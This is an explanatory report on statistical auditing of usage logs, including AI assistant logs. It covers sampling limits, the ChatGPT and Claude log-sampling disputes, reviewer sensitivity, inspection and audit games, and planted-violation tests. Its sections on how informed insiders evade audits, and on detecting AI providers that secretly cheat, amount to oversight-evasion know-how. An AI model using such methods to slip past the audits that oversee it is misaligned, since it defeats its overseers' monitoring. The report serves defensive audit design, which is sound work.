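Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If the auditor read 1,500 administrator sessions and 1,500 others and found no misuse, the upper limit on misuse by administrators would be 18 sessions, but the limit for everyone else would double, from about 10,000 sessions to about 20,000. This trade-off may well be worthwhile if one bad export would be worse than thousands of minor violations.

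Risk-weighted sampling gives each session its own chance of selection. The hospital could read each night-time session with a probability of 50% and each daytime session with a probability of 2%. To estimate the total amount of snooping, the auditor would count each night-time case found as two cases and each daytime case as 50, the inverse of their selection probabilities. If the audit found no misuse, there could still be up to four misused sessions at night and up to 148 in the daytime. The daytime limit matters more if the hospital has guessed wrong about when people snoop.

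All these limits hold only if the auditor knows each record's chance of selection. In a hand-picked sample, that chance is unknown, and for many records it is zero. If a ward manager chooses 1,000 sessions to show the auditor, all 1,000 could be proper even if every other session involved snooping. No formula can rule that out, and a larger hand-picked sample would have the same problem.

Reading only the sessions that a filter has flagged creates the same gap. If the hospital's reviewers read all 600 flagged sessions and found no violations, they would still have no statistical limit on violations in the other 19,400. They could fix this with modest extra work by also reading a random 300 of the unflagged sessions. If those were clean too, the limit would be about 190 unflagged sessions with violations. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar mixture for comprehension audits, in which auditors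 choose most cases themselves and select some at random.

### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Lawyers have argued over many of these points in the copyright case that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and much of the evidence is in its logs. They are looking for outputs rather than users who broke a rule, but the sampling problem is the same.

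According to a brief by OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list of metadata, which gives details such as a conversation's date but not its text.

In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) noted that the publishers and their expert expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of outputs to contain relevant material. At those rates, a random sample of 20 million conversations would include 200 to 1,200 with such material, and the chance of missing it all was practically zero. The sample's size therefore mattered mainly for how precisely it could measure the rate.

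Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics disagreed with the company about how precise a sample needed to be. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), both sides used a prevalence of 0.006% in their calculations, but the publishers wanted 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered 1 million because they would accept different margins of error. For rare events, the 95% margin, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of relevant records in the sample. A sample of 1 million would contain about 60 relevant records, for a margin of 25%, while 24.5 million would contain about 1,470, for a margin of 5%. According to the legal database Midpage, the court chose 5 million, with a margin of about 11.3%.

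By the same formula, the margin for the 20 million ChatGPT conversations would be between 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to estimate an overall rate but not to break it down in detail. If 200 relevant conversations were spread evenly over two years, each month would have about eight, with a margin of roughly 70%.

The music publishers also argued that 1 million records were too few to capture rarer events, such as Anthropic's founder allegedly using Claude to search for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that a sample can be adequate even if it is a small fraction of the log. Anthropic was right about estimating a rate, but a small sample will probably miss a particular event, as the publishers argued.

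In the OpenAI case, the sides then disagreed over who could see the sample. OpenAI wanted to run search terms over the 20 million conversations and hand over only the matches, since the publishers themselves estimated that more than 99.99% were irrelevant to their claims. It argued that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. After AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

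Magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and relying on an existing protective order would be inadequate. A district judge upheld her order in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Producing the whole sample reduced privacy, but it had a statistical advantage over producing only the search matches, because someone with the full sample can check what the search terms missed.

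The hardest dispute is whether the sample represents ChatGPT's use at all. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected. By their account, OpenAI had allowed more than a million of these to be deleted and lost another 731,402 to a processing error. They say the replacements left the sample short of conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages, one of the ways it obtained their articles. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. In an earlier filing quoted in the motion, OpenAI maintained that the sample represents its conversation data as a whole.

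Replacing deleted conversations with surviving ones biases a sample only if the two groups differ, but the bias can then be large. Suppose that 0.003% of surviving conversations and 0.03% of deleted ones reproduce an article, and that 1 million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample have been deleted. The original selection would have contained about 870 examples. With surviving conversations as replacements, the sample would contain about 600, nearly a third fewer. Drawing a larger sample from the surviving conversations would make the estimate more precise but leave the bias unchanged.

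The two sides could test whether deleted chats are different. In June 2025, OpenAI offered to sample millions of conversations to see whether those marked for deletion held more evidence of people evading paywalls (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*). The news publishers objected that the plan would not give reliable results.

A rate averaged over two years can also hide a change partway through. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. In the Claude case, Magistrate Judge Van Keulen (2025) had required the sample to include records from before and after the music publishers sued.

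If none of the 20 million sampled conversations had reproduced an article, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the reproduction rate at about 0.000015% of the conversations available for selection. That limit would not have applied to conversations OpenAI had already deleted. It also would not have covered business customers or software developers, whose use was outside the sample from the start, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

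## When reviewers and filters miss misuse

The limits in the previous section assumed perfect reviewers. If a share p of sessions involves misuse and the reviewer's sensitivity is only Se, a randomly chosen session produces a recognised violation with probability p × Se. For n random sessions,

P(clean sample) = (1 − p × Se)^n

and the 95% upper limit on prevalence becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

In the earlier example, a clean sample of 3,000 sessions from a log of 10 million gave a limit of 0.1%. If the reviewers recognise only 20% of misuse, the limit is 0.5%, or 50,000 sessions instead of 10,000. The auditor would have to read 15,000 sessions to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

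A small audit can be useless if the reviewer often fails to recognise misuse. Staff in Alameda check ten police camera searches a year, and an officer who types a false but plausible reason leaves a record that looks proper. Suppose the reviewer recognises 20% of improper searches. Even if all 10,413 searches in 2025 had been improper, a sample of ten would have come back clean 11% of the time, so a clean result could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that every search was improper.

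Reviewers can miss misuse even when they read the whole log. If reviewers with 20% sensitivity read all 10 million sessions and found nothing, up to 13 sessions could still involve misuse. An employee who copied the customer database once would go undetected 80% of the time. If software screens the log first, Se has to account for both the software and the reviewers. For example, if a filter flags 60% of misuse and reviewers recognise 80% of the misuse it flags, the combined sensitivity is 48%.

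### Lessons from animal disease

Vets have worked on the same problem for decades. A country that exports cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, and it can do so only by testing some animals with an imperfect test and finding nothing. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) gives an exact formula for imperfect tests and finite populations. Most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, assumptions that Cameron and Baldock called "virtually always invalid". The simpler formulas above match those in *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012).

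Vets first choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that they want the survey to be able to detect. They then calculate the chance of finding at least one case if the disease were present at that level, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. This chance is the same quantity as an audit's detection probability.

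They usually ignore false alarms in this calculation because they investigate every positive test until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. Auditors who investigate every flag can do the same, but the extra checks may also rule out real misuse. USDA APHIS, the US animal health agency, warns that a testing protocol with almost no false positives will miss more real cases. An auditor should therefore use the sensitivity of the whole process, including the final decision on whether the evidence is strong enough.

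A Nordic study of the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause fatal disease in people, shows how much this matters. Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway had never found the parasite and wanted to justify strict rules on imported pets. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) estimated how likely the three countries were to be free of it, using scenario trees, a method that Martin, Cameron and Greiner published in 2007. A scenario tree sets out every path from an infected population to a positive or negative test, with a probability at each branch.

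Wahlström and colleagues assumed that a meat inspector would notice an infected pig's lesions about 10% of the time, send a sample to a laboratory in about 20% of those cases, and get a correct diagnosis from about 40% of the samples. Under these assumptions, inspection would catch less than 1% of infected pigs.

Between 2000 and 2009, Sweden inspected about 88,000 pigs and 207,000 wild boars for a parasite. The wild boar inspections had only about a 3% chance of detecting it in their best year, and the pig inspections never reached 1%. Tests on a few hundred foxes a year were far more likely to detect it, because foxes are much more likely to carry the parasite and the tests used on them were much better.

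Better reviewers can improve detection more than extra records can. In some years, people without specialist training dissected about 1,000 rodents in Sweden to look for a parasite. Wahlström and colleagues estimated that these people would identify about 9% of infected rodents, which gave a 20% chance a year of detecting the parasite. With expert biologists, as in Finland, the same number of rodents would have given an 88% chance.

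### The records that nobody reads

Even if reviewers cleared all 600 of the hospital's flagged sessions, the result would set no statistical limit on how much snooping occurred in the 19,400 unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, a paper about filters that choose which items people review.

The proof compares two hospitals with identical flagged sessions. Each also has 19,400 unflagged sessions, which are all proper at the first hospital and all involve snooping at the second. An auditor who reads only flagged sessions sees the same evidence at both hospitals and has to set the same upper limit on misuse. That limit must be at least 19,400 to hold at the second hospital, so the auditor has learned nothing about the unflagged sessions at either.

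This result applies to an auditor who knows nothing about how well the filter works. If earlier tests had shown that the filter flags 60% of snooping, a scan with no confirmed cases would be good evidence against widespread snooping. But those tests must have used violations that the filter could have missed, and the 60% must still hold for the kinds of snooping that happen now.

Otherwise, the auditor has to sample the unflagged sessions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove how large that sample must be. Suppose there are N₀ unflagged records and the auditor wants to rule out m or more missed violations with 95% confidence. Any method that always succeeds when nothing has been missed must read at least 0.95 × N₀/m unflagged records on average. This minimum holds even if the auditor chooses each record based on the ones already read. A simple random sample needs at most about 3 × N₀/m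 records, or about three times the minimum.

| Missed violations to rule out, among 19,400 unflagged sessions | Fewest sessions any method could read, on average | Simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 185 | 573 |
| 10 or more | 1,843 | about 5,020 |
| 1 or more | 18,430 | 18,430 |

A modest sample can therefore rule out a large failure of the filter, but not a single missed case.

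The sample also helps estimate the smallest share of violations the filter could have caught. The hospital's reviewers confirmed 80 flagged violations. Even if a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions were clean, the unflagged sessions could still include up to about 190 more. The filter may therefore have caught as few as 80 of 270 violations, or 30%. The hospital would need a larger sample to claim that its filter catches most snooping.

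Finding even one missed case considerably raises the upper limit on how many a filter could have missed. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter leaves 70,000 items unflagged and the auditor reads 300 of them. If none of the 300 is relevant, the filter could have missed up to 853 relevant items, at 97.5% confidence. If one is relevant, the limit rises to 1,287, and if two are, to 1,668.

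These guarantees hold only if the auditor chooses the filter and the sampling rule before seeing the results. Suppose the hospital's sample includes a nurse whom the filter missed, and the hospital adjusts the filter to catch her. It can't then use the other 299 sessions to certify the new filter, because it used that sample to design the filter, so it needs a fresh one.

The basic guarantees also assume that reviewers judge every sampled record correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari relax this assumption for the limit on missed cases. The auditor can divide that limit by the lowest sensitivity the reviewers could plausibly have. If the hospital's reviewers recognise at least half of the snooping cases they read, the limit of 190 becomes about 385.

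### Turning a clean result into a probability

To work out how likely misuse is after a clean audit, readers need Bayes' rule, which combines the result with how likely misuse was beforehand. Let q be the chance, before the audit, that a stated amount of misuse took place, and let D be the audit's detection probability for that amount. If the auditor never reports misuse that didn't happen, then

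P(misuse | clean audit) = q × (1 − D) / (1 − q × D)

Suppose there was a 10% chance that somebody at the hospital had been snooping regularly. If the audit had a 30% chance of detecting the snooping, a clean result lowers that 10% only to 7.2%, whereas with a 95% chance of detection it falls to 0.55%.

| Chance of misuse before the audit | After a clean audit with 30% detection | With 80% detection | With 95% detection |
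|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 4.8% |

Two readers who start with different suspicions will reach different conclusions from the same weak audit, even if neither makes a mistake. Strong evidence brings their conclusions closer together. In the tapeworm study, Sweden tested only 11 foxes in 2000. That year's surveillance raised the probability that the country was free of the parasite from 50% to 53%, or from 80% to 82%, depending on the starting assumption. After nine more years of mostly much better surveillance, the starting assumption made no noticeable difference.

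How much a clean audit should reduce suspicion also depends on how common the suspected misuse would be. An audit with a 95% chance of detecting misuse in 1% of sessions has only about a 26% chance of detecting it in 0.1% of them. If the probability of misuse was 10% before the audit, a clean result would lower it to 0.55% for misuse in 1% of sessions, but only to 7.6% for misuse in 0.1% of them.

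Sweden soon ran into this problem. Wahlström and colleagues calculated a 99% probability that the country was free of the tapeworm at the end of 2009. They published this in February 2011. Sweden first detected the parasite that same month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014). Tests on 2,985 foxes then showed that it was established in three regions, at a prevalence of about 0.1%.

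The 99% figure assumed a design prevalence of 1% in foxes, ten times what later tests found. Wahlström and colleagues had also tried 0.05%, which lowered the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite to 54%. They had suggested that the parasite might already be present below the design prevalence. It may also have arrived after 2009, though its presence in three regions makes a very recent arrival less likely. The parasite probably wasn't common, as the calculation indicated, but a reader who remembered only "99% free" would have been badly misled.

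### Several clean audits in a row

Organisations often point to a long record of clean audits. If the audits are independent, each one multiplies the odds of misuse by 1 − D. Ten such audits with 30% detection each would lower a 10% chance of misuse to about 0.3%, which is lower than a single clean audit with 95% detection would leave it.

But ten audits that all miss the same kinds of misuse may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose the hospital's filter flags only lookups at night and lookups of patients who share the user's surname. It will always miss a nurse who looks up her former partner at midday. If there is a 30% chance that any misuse is of a kind the filter catches, the first audit has a 30% chance of revealing it, and the next nine can't reveal anything more. After ten clean audits the chance of misuse is still 7.2%, the same as after one.

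Most real cases lie in between, and even a small shared blind spot can matter more than the number of audits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any misuse is of a kind the method can never detect, and each audit has a 37.5% chance of catching any other kind. A single audit still has a 30% chance of detecting misuse if it is there. Ten clean audits lower a 10% chance of misuse to about 2.3%, and a thousand would lower it only to 2.2%.

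Drawing a new random sample each time doesn't help reviewers recognise types of misuse they have been missing. If Anthropic repeated its election review every week with the same model and the same question, Claude would probably keep missing any type of request it failed to recognise the first time. A different source of evidence would help more. The hospital could compare the assistant's log with the patient database's own access records, or follow up patients' complaints. Wahlström and colleagues benefited from this kind of variety by combining tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, rodents, pigs and wild boars.

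Old results also lose value because misuse can start after an audit, and Sergeant gives formulas for this. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone at the hospital starts snooping and carries on until caught. If the hospital passes an independent audit every year, and each audit has a 30% chance of detecting snooping, the chance that someone is snooping just after a clean audit settles at about 12%, no matter how many audits the hospital passes. With a 95% chance of detection, it settles at about 0.3%.

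### When a weak check is enough

Even a very weak check can catch a persistent offender. If each violation has an independent 1% chance of detection, a person who commits 300 of them has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once.

The calculation holds if the auditor reads a random 1% of sessions and recognises all the misuse in them, because the chances of catching each violation are then independent. If the auditor instead reads every session but recognises only 1% of the methods people use to hide misuse, 300 violations by the same method are hardly more likely to be caught than one.

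*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to audit AI providers instead of their users. A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the provider is running a smaller one, reducing the numerical precision of its calculations, or billing for more text than the model produced. Proving that the provider handled every request as promised would be far too slow, because each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer.

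IMMACULATE therefore checks very few answers. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from changing its claimed model later. With each answer, it also commits to a record of the scores the model gave to possible next words. The auditor sends queries that look like a normal customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers. The proof compares the recorded scores with those the claimed model would give at full precision. Rounding errors from running the claimed model produce small differences, while a cheaper model produces larger ones.

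Guo and colleagues tested the method on four open models, with questions from three public datasets. When they replaced a large model with a smaller one, the method caught between 42% and 99% of the affected answers, depending on the model and dataset. When they only reduced the numerical precision, it caught between 1.3% and 10.3%.

Even at the lowest of these rates, enough random audits can expose a cheating provider. If a provider cheats on 10% of queries and the check catches 1% of the affected answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and 3,000 audits have a 95% chance. As with other random samples, these chances don't depend on the provider's total number of queries. The method, including record-keeping, slowed the provider's normal service by 1% or less.

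Allowing for false alarms weakens the test in practice. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers would trigger a flag, but they extrapolated this from a test of only a few thousand. At that rate, an honest provider facing 3,000 audits a day could still get a false flag about once a month. They therefore allow three flags a day before rejecting a provider, which cuts the daily chance of catching the cheating provider from 95% to about 35%. If the days are independent, the cheating provider's chance of escaping for a whole month is still far below one in 10,000.

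This method works because a provider has to cheat on many queries to save much money. Guo and colleagues assume it cheats on at least 10% of them. If the provider cheated on only 0.1%, 3,000 audits would have about a 3% chance of producing even one flag. An employee stealing a customer database, by contrast, may need only one session. The method also depends on the provider being unable to tell the auditor's queries from a customer's. If it could, it would answer the auditor honestly.

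## Insiders who know how the audit works

The sampling formulas so far assume that misuse stays where it is while the auditor draws records. An informed insider, someone with authorised access who knows how the audit works, can move it to where the auditor won't look.

Suppose an auditor reads the AI logs of two of a company's ten departments each year and recognises any misuse there. If the auditor always picks the same two, the audit will never catch an insider in the other eight. If the auditor picks two at random each year, every department has a 20% chance of selection, and an insider who misuses the system every year has a 33% chance of going undetected for five years.

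Both plans cover a fifth of the company, so in any one year they are equally likely to catch a person who knows nothing about the audit and could be in any department. Randomising helps against people who know the plan.

Under the Clean Air Act, many air pollution monitoring stations in the United States report only once every six days, on a predictable schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure the other five days and found significantly worse air on them. The gap was 1.6%, according to Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon*, and where stations had closed, pollution on the old monitoring days rose to match other days. The average difference is small, but Zou found that polluters cut back on monitored days especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard, when accurate readings matter most.

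### Inspection games

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as possible nuclear tests. Because the inspected side might tamper with the population to lower the chance of detection, Dresher treated sampling as a game between two players. In such games, the inspector has limited resources, and the inspectee must obey a rule but may gain by breaking it. These games now also model problems in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present them as an extension of ordinary statistical testing.

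Ticket inspection is a simple example, and *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) solves it in general form. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine for not paying is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company +2, passenger −3 | Company +59, passenger −60 |
| Company doesn't check | Company +3, passenger −3 | Company 0, passenger 0 |

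If the company checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money. If it checked nobody, nobody would pay and checking would become profitable. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides act partly at random. The company checks with the probability p that makes paying and dodging equally costly:

3 = 60 × p, so p = 5%

Passengers dodge at the rate r at which a check just pays for itself:

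1 = 60 × r, so r ≈ 1.7%

The fare doesn't appear in the second equation, so doubling it would leave the share of dodgers unchanged, though it would double the number of checks. Incentives often have unexpected effects in these games. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, for example, describes a version in which giving inspectors more reason to enforce the law leads to more violations.

In Munich, the frequency of checks roughly matched the first equation, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them, so they were checked less often than the average passenger.

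### When the expected penalty deters

Let G be what a person gains from undetected misuse, L what the person loses if the audit exposes it, and D the chance that it does. Someone who weighs only these three things will obey the rule if D × L is greater than (1 − D) × G, which means

D > G / (G + L)

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter an insider if the loss from being caught is nine times the gain. In the earlier hospital example, each act of snooping had a 3.6% chance of becoming a finding, so the loss would have to be about 27 times the gain. Losing a job may well outweigh a moment's curiosity about a neighbour by that much, but probably not a large payment for the patient database.

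False accusations weaken deterrence, because people who may suffer even if they behave well have less to lose by misbehaving. In Avenhaus's model, if innocent people face a probability α of a false accusation that does them harm F, the chance of detection needed for deterrence rises to (G + αF) / (G + L). With a gain G of 1, a loss L of 9, and a 5% risk of a false accusation that does harm of 4, it rises from 10% to 12%.

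Inspectors can often do better by announcing their inspection rate. In a version of the inspection game that the mathematician Michael Maschler studied in 1966, the inspector commits to a probability and uses a verifiable random device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide each time whether to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the inspectee then obeys the rule as long as inspections remain, so the inspector never catches a violation. A clean audit is therefore ambiguous, because an audit finds nothing if it deters all misuse or if insiders have learned to avoid it. Readers need some idea of D to tell which is more likely.

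Maschler's result assumes that people obey when obeying and cheating are equally attractive. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) more pessimistically assumes that when several outcomes are stable, people who might lie to obtain benefits or credit settle on the worst one for the auditor. An auditor can allow for such people by checking slightly more often than the threshold requires. The paper also proves, under some further assumptions, that adjusting audit rates after seeing everyone's claims works no better than fixing them in advance.

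An insider who can count inspections has a further advantage. Suppose an auditor makes two visits in ten weeks, choosing the weeks at random. There is an 80% chance that both visits happen before the last week, and an insider who has seen both knows that the remaining weeks are safe. The auditor's best schedule therefore makes late visits more likely. If being caught would hurt the insider as much as succeeding would help, von Stengel's formulas give a schedule that lowers the chance of a safe last week from 80% to 64%.

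Auditors of usage logs can more simply wait until the ten weeks are over and then choose which two to audit, so the insider has no audits to count during that time. This works only if the organisation still has the logs by then.

### Audit games

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adapted this theory to organisations that hold personal data, such as hospitals and banks. In its basic model, an auditor can check only one of several targets, such as patient records, and also sets the punishment. Harsher punishment has a drawback, because a fearful workplace may be less productive. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each target, and the insider then picks the most attractive target.

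The insider knows these probabilities but not which target the auditor will draw. Blocki and colleagues defend this assumption with the computer security principle that a system should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works.

Suppose an insider would gain 8 from reading a celebrity's record and 2 from reading a neighbour's, but nothing if the auditor checks that record, and the auditor can check only one. If the auditor always checks the celebrity's record, the insider reads the neighbour's and gains 2. If the auditor tosses a coin, the insider reads the celebrity's, for an expected gain of 4. If the auditor checks the celebrity's record 80% of the time and the neighbour's 20%, the expected gain from reading either is 1.6, the lowest the auditor can achieve by checking alone. A penalty above 4 for being caught would let the auditor deter both kinds of snooping.

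*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) made the earlier models more realistic by allowing for several auditors who can each check only certain violations, and for punishments that vary by target.

Hospitals also have far more alerts than they can check. On a typical workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff accessed the record system about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts, according to *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018). If an auditor always checks the most serious types of alert first, insiders who know the ranking can choose violations near the bottom. The paper's method randomises the order of the types and caps the time spent on each. It outperformed simpler policies on Vanderbilt's logs and on a set of credit card applications.

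They assume that insiders have complete information about the audit policy, which may overstate what most employees know. But they also assume that nobody can tamper with the alert logs, which favours the auditor.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied a narrower set of alerts at Vanderbilt, such as those for staff who opened the record of a neighbour or of someone with the same surname. There were about 461 alerts a day, of seven types. With an expert's help, they assigned numbers to what an insider would gain from each type of snooping and lose if caught. For a shared surname, the gain was 400 and the loss 2,000, so the auditor would have to check a sixth of those alerts to deter snooping. By the same formula, deterring all seven types would take about 72 checks on an average day. In the main experiment the auditor could make only 50, so at least one type of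 snooping remained worth the risk.

Warnings can make up some of the shortfall. Suppose the auditor can check only 10% of the shared-surname alerts. Without warnings, an insider would go ahead and escape 90% of the time. Now suppose the system warns a random 60% of the users who set off this alert that someone may investigate, and the auditor checks only warned users. A warned user's chance of being checked is 10/60, or one in six, which is just enough to make an insider give up. The insider now succeeds only in the 40% of cases without a warning. To stop people from trying again, Yan and colleagues set aside part of the audit budget for repeated attempts.

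Warnings also deter honest staff. At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who saw a warning gave up on opening the record. Most alerts are false alarms, so many of these users probably had a good reason to open it.

### Advantages that insiders may hold

In these models, insiders know the audit policy but have little power over the audit itself. Real insiders may have more.

| Advantage | Effect on the audit | Example |
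|---|---|---|
| Knowing the schedule | The auditor looks at unusually clean periods or departments | Polluters who cut back on monitored days |
| Supplying the stated purpose | The reviewer judges the record partly by the insider's own account | Police officers who give vague reasons for camera searches |
| Influencing the scope | The population leaves out some of the misuse | A manager who helps to write the audit plan |
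| Using another person's account | The log names the wrong person | Intruders who used stolen credentials to reach Claude |
| Controlling the records | The auditor draws a sample from a false or incomplete log | Bernard Madoff, whose firm invented its trading records |

Some insiders can also see whether anyone suspects them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case files for signs of an investigation.

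The effects of these advantages multiply. If an insider at the hospital halved the chance of a usable record, and a plausible excuse cut the chance of recognition from 50% to 10%, the chance of a finding would fall from 3.6% to 0.36%.

A stated purpose is most useful when reviewers can compare it with something the insider doesn't control. In 2018 Vanderbilt announced that staff opening a public figure's record would see a warning and have to justify the access. A reviewer can check a reason such as "covering for a colleague" against the duty roster, but "clinical need" gives them little to check.

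Gaps in the records may also be informative. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* develops a test for whether local governments skip pollution monitoring when they expect bad air. The test compares when monitors shut down with when the same governments issued air quality alerts. An auditor of usage logs could similarly check whether logging failures coincide with sensitive events, such as the arrival of a famous patient.

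### Controls against informed insiders

Tamper-evident logs make later changes visible. In a common design, each entry carries a short code calculated from its contents and from the previous entry's code. To hide a change to an old entry, someone would have to recalculate every later code, and an auditor who had kept a copy of the latest code would still notice. But an entry that gives a false purpose will pass this check, and the log cannot reveal activity that the system never recorded.

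Separation of duties means that no one both uses a system and controls the checks on that use. At the hospital, the ward manager would not administer the log, choose the sample or close alerts about the ward. This removes much of an insider's influence over the audit's scope and records. It fails if the people involved collude, and it achieves little if the independent reviewer accepts the manager's explanations without checking them.

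Insiders cannot know in advance which records the auditor will read if the selection is unannounced. The auditor can publish the sampling rate and method, as long as nobody can predict which records will be drawn. But random selection doesn't make disguised misuse easier to recognise.

### Careless misusers

Many people who misuse a system take no precautions. UC Davis Health's *Grace under pressure, part 2* (2025) describes a hospital employee who opened a relative's record without a clear work-related reason. Monitoring software detected the access, and the hospital took corrective measures.

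A warning may be enough to stop such people. In 2018 a large medical centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening records without authorisation, according to Veeva's *The effectiveness of email alerting on reducing employees unauthorized access*. The centre emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access. Becker's Hospital Review's *How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees* reports that four of them did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email.

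That is a very large difference, though the evidence has weaknesses. The trial's registry entry describes random assignment, but the published title calls it nonrandomised. One author ran Protenus, a firm that sells compliance analytics, according to HIPAA Journal. The trial also included only employees the software had already flagged. If the centre used the same software to count repeat offences, anyone who had learned to avoid its alerts would be counted as not having reoffended.

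Even people who try to cover their tracks can make mistakes. London's Metropolitan Police fired the head of its volunteer force for using his work phone to copy intimate images of a woman, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir*. He had deleted the copies from the phone, but investigators found out during a week-long operation that used workplace monitoring and Palantir's AI software.

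Ordinary audits catch and deter many people. But the cases they uncover cannot be used to estimate what share of all misusers are careless, because careful misusers are less likely to be caught.

A clean audit is also much stronger evidence against careless misuse than against careful misuse. Suppose that before an audit there was a 9% chance that the hospital had a careless snooper, a 1% chance that it had an informed insider, and a 90% chance that it had neither. If the audit catches a careless snooper 80% of the time and an informed insider 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a careless snooper from 9% to 1.9%. The chance of an informed insider stays at about 1%, so its share of the total risk rises from a tenth to about a third.

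## Tests with planted violations

Most of the calculations so far depend on sensitivity, which an ordinary audit cannot measure. The hospital's reviewers confirmed 80 violations among the 500 flagged sessions they read. Their sensitivity is the number of violations they recognised divided by the total number in those sessions, and nobody knows that total.

A planted test avoids this problem by adding a known number of invented violations to the log. If the hospital adds 50 invented snooping sessions and the audit reports 30 of them, the audit's measured sensitivity is 60%. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so a cautious auditor would use 45% when calculating the upper limit on prevalence. Even if the audit caught all 50, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 94%.

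### Building the test

The invented sessions have to look real under the checks reviewers normally make. Each one needs a believable patient, a staff member with a reason to be logged in, and matching duty roster entries. Reviewers must not know which sessions are invented, so someone outside the review team keeps the list and steps in before the hospital disciplines anyone for snooping that did not happen.

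Where the planted cases enter the process determines which parts the test covers. If the hospital added them to the sessions already flagged for review, it would test its reviewers but not its filter. A fuller test would have an employee open dummy patient records through the AI assistant, which would check the filter too and show whether the system logs such access at all.

The test needs legitimate sessions too, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted violation. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on checking whether AI agents follow policies, describes an AI judge that flagged 77% of about 200 cases as violations, while two human annotators flagged 20%. The judge missed only four of the violations the annotators flagged, but it also flagged 121 cases they had cleared.

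Very low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to measure. If Claude wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 50,000, false alarms would account for all five cases in Anthropic's election review. To show that the rate is lower than that, a tester would need about 150,000 conversations known to be innocent, with no false alarms among them. Having people read the five flagged conversations would take much less work, if privacy rules allowed it.

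### Rare targets

Reviewers' sensitivity also depends on how often they encounter violations. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this by slipping 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The additions only raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans, half of which had cancer, in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers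 missed during normal work, so those seven were visible to readers who expected to see cancer.

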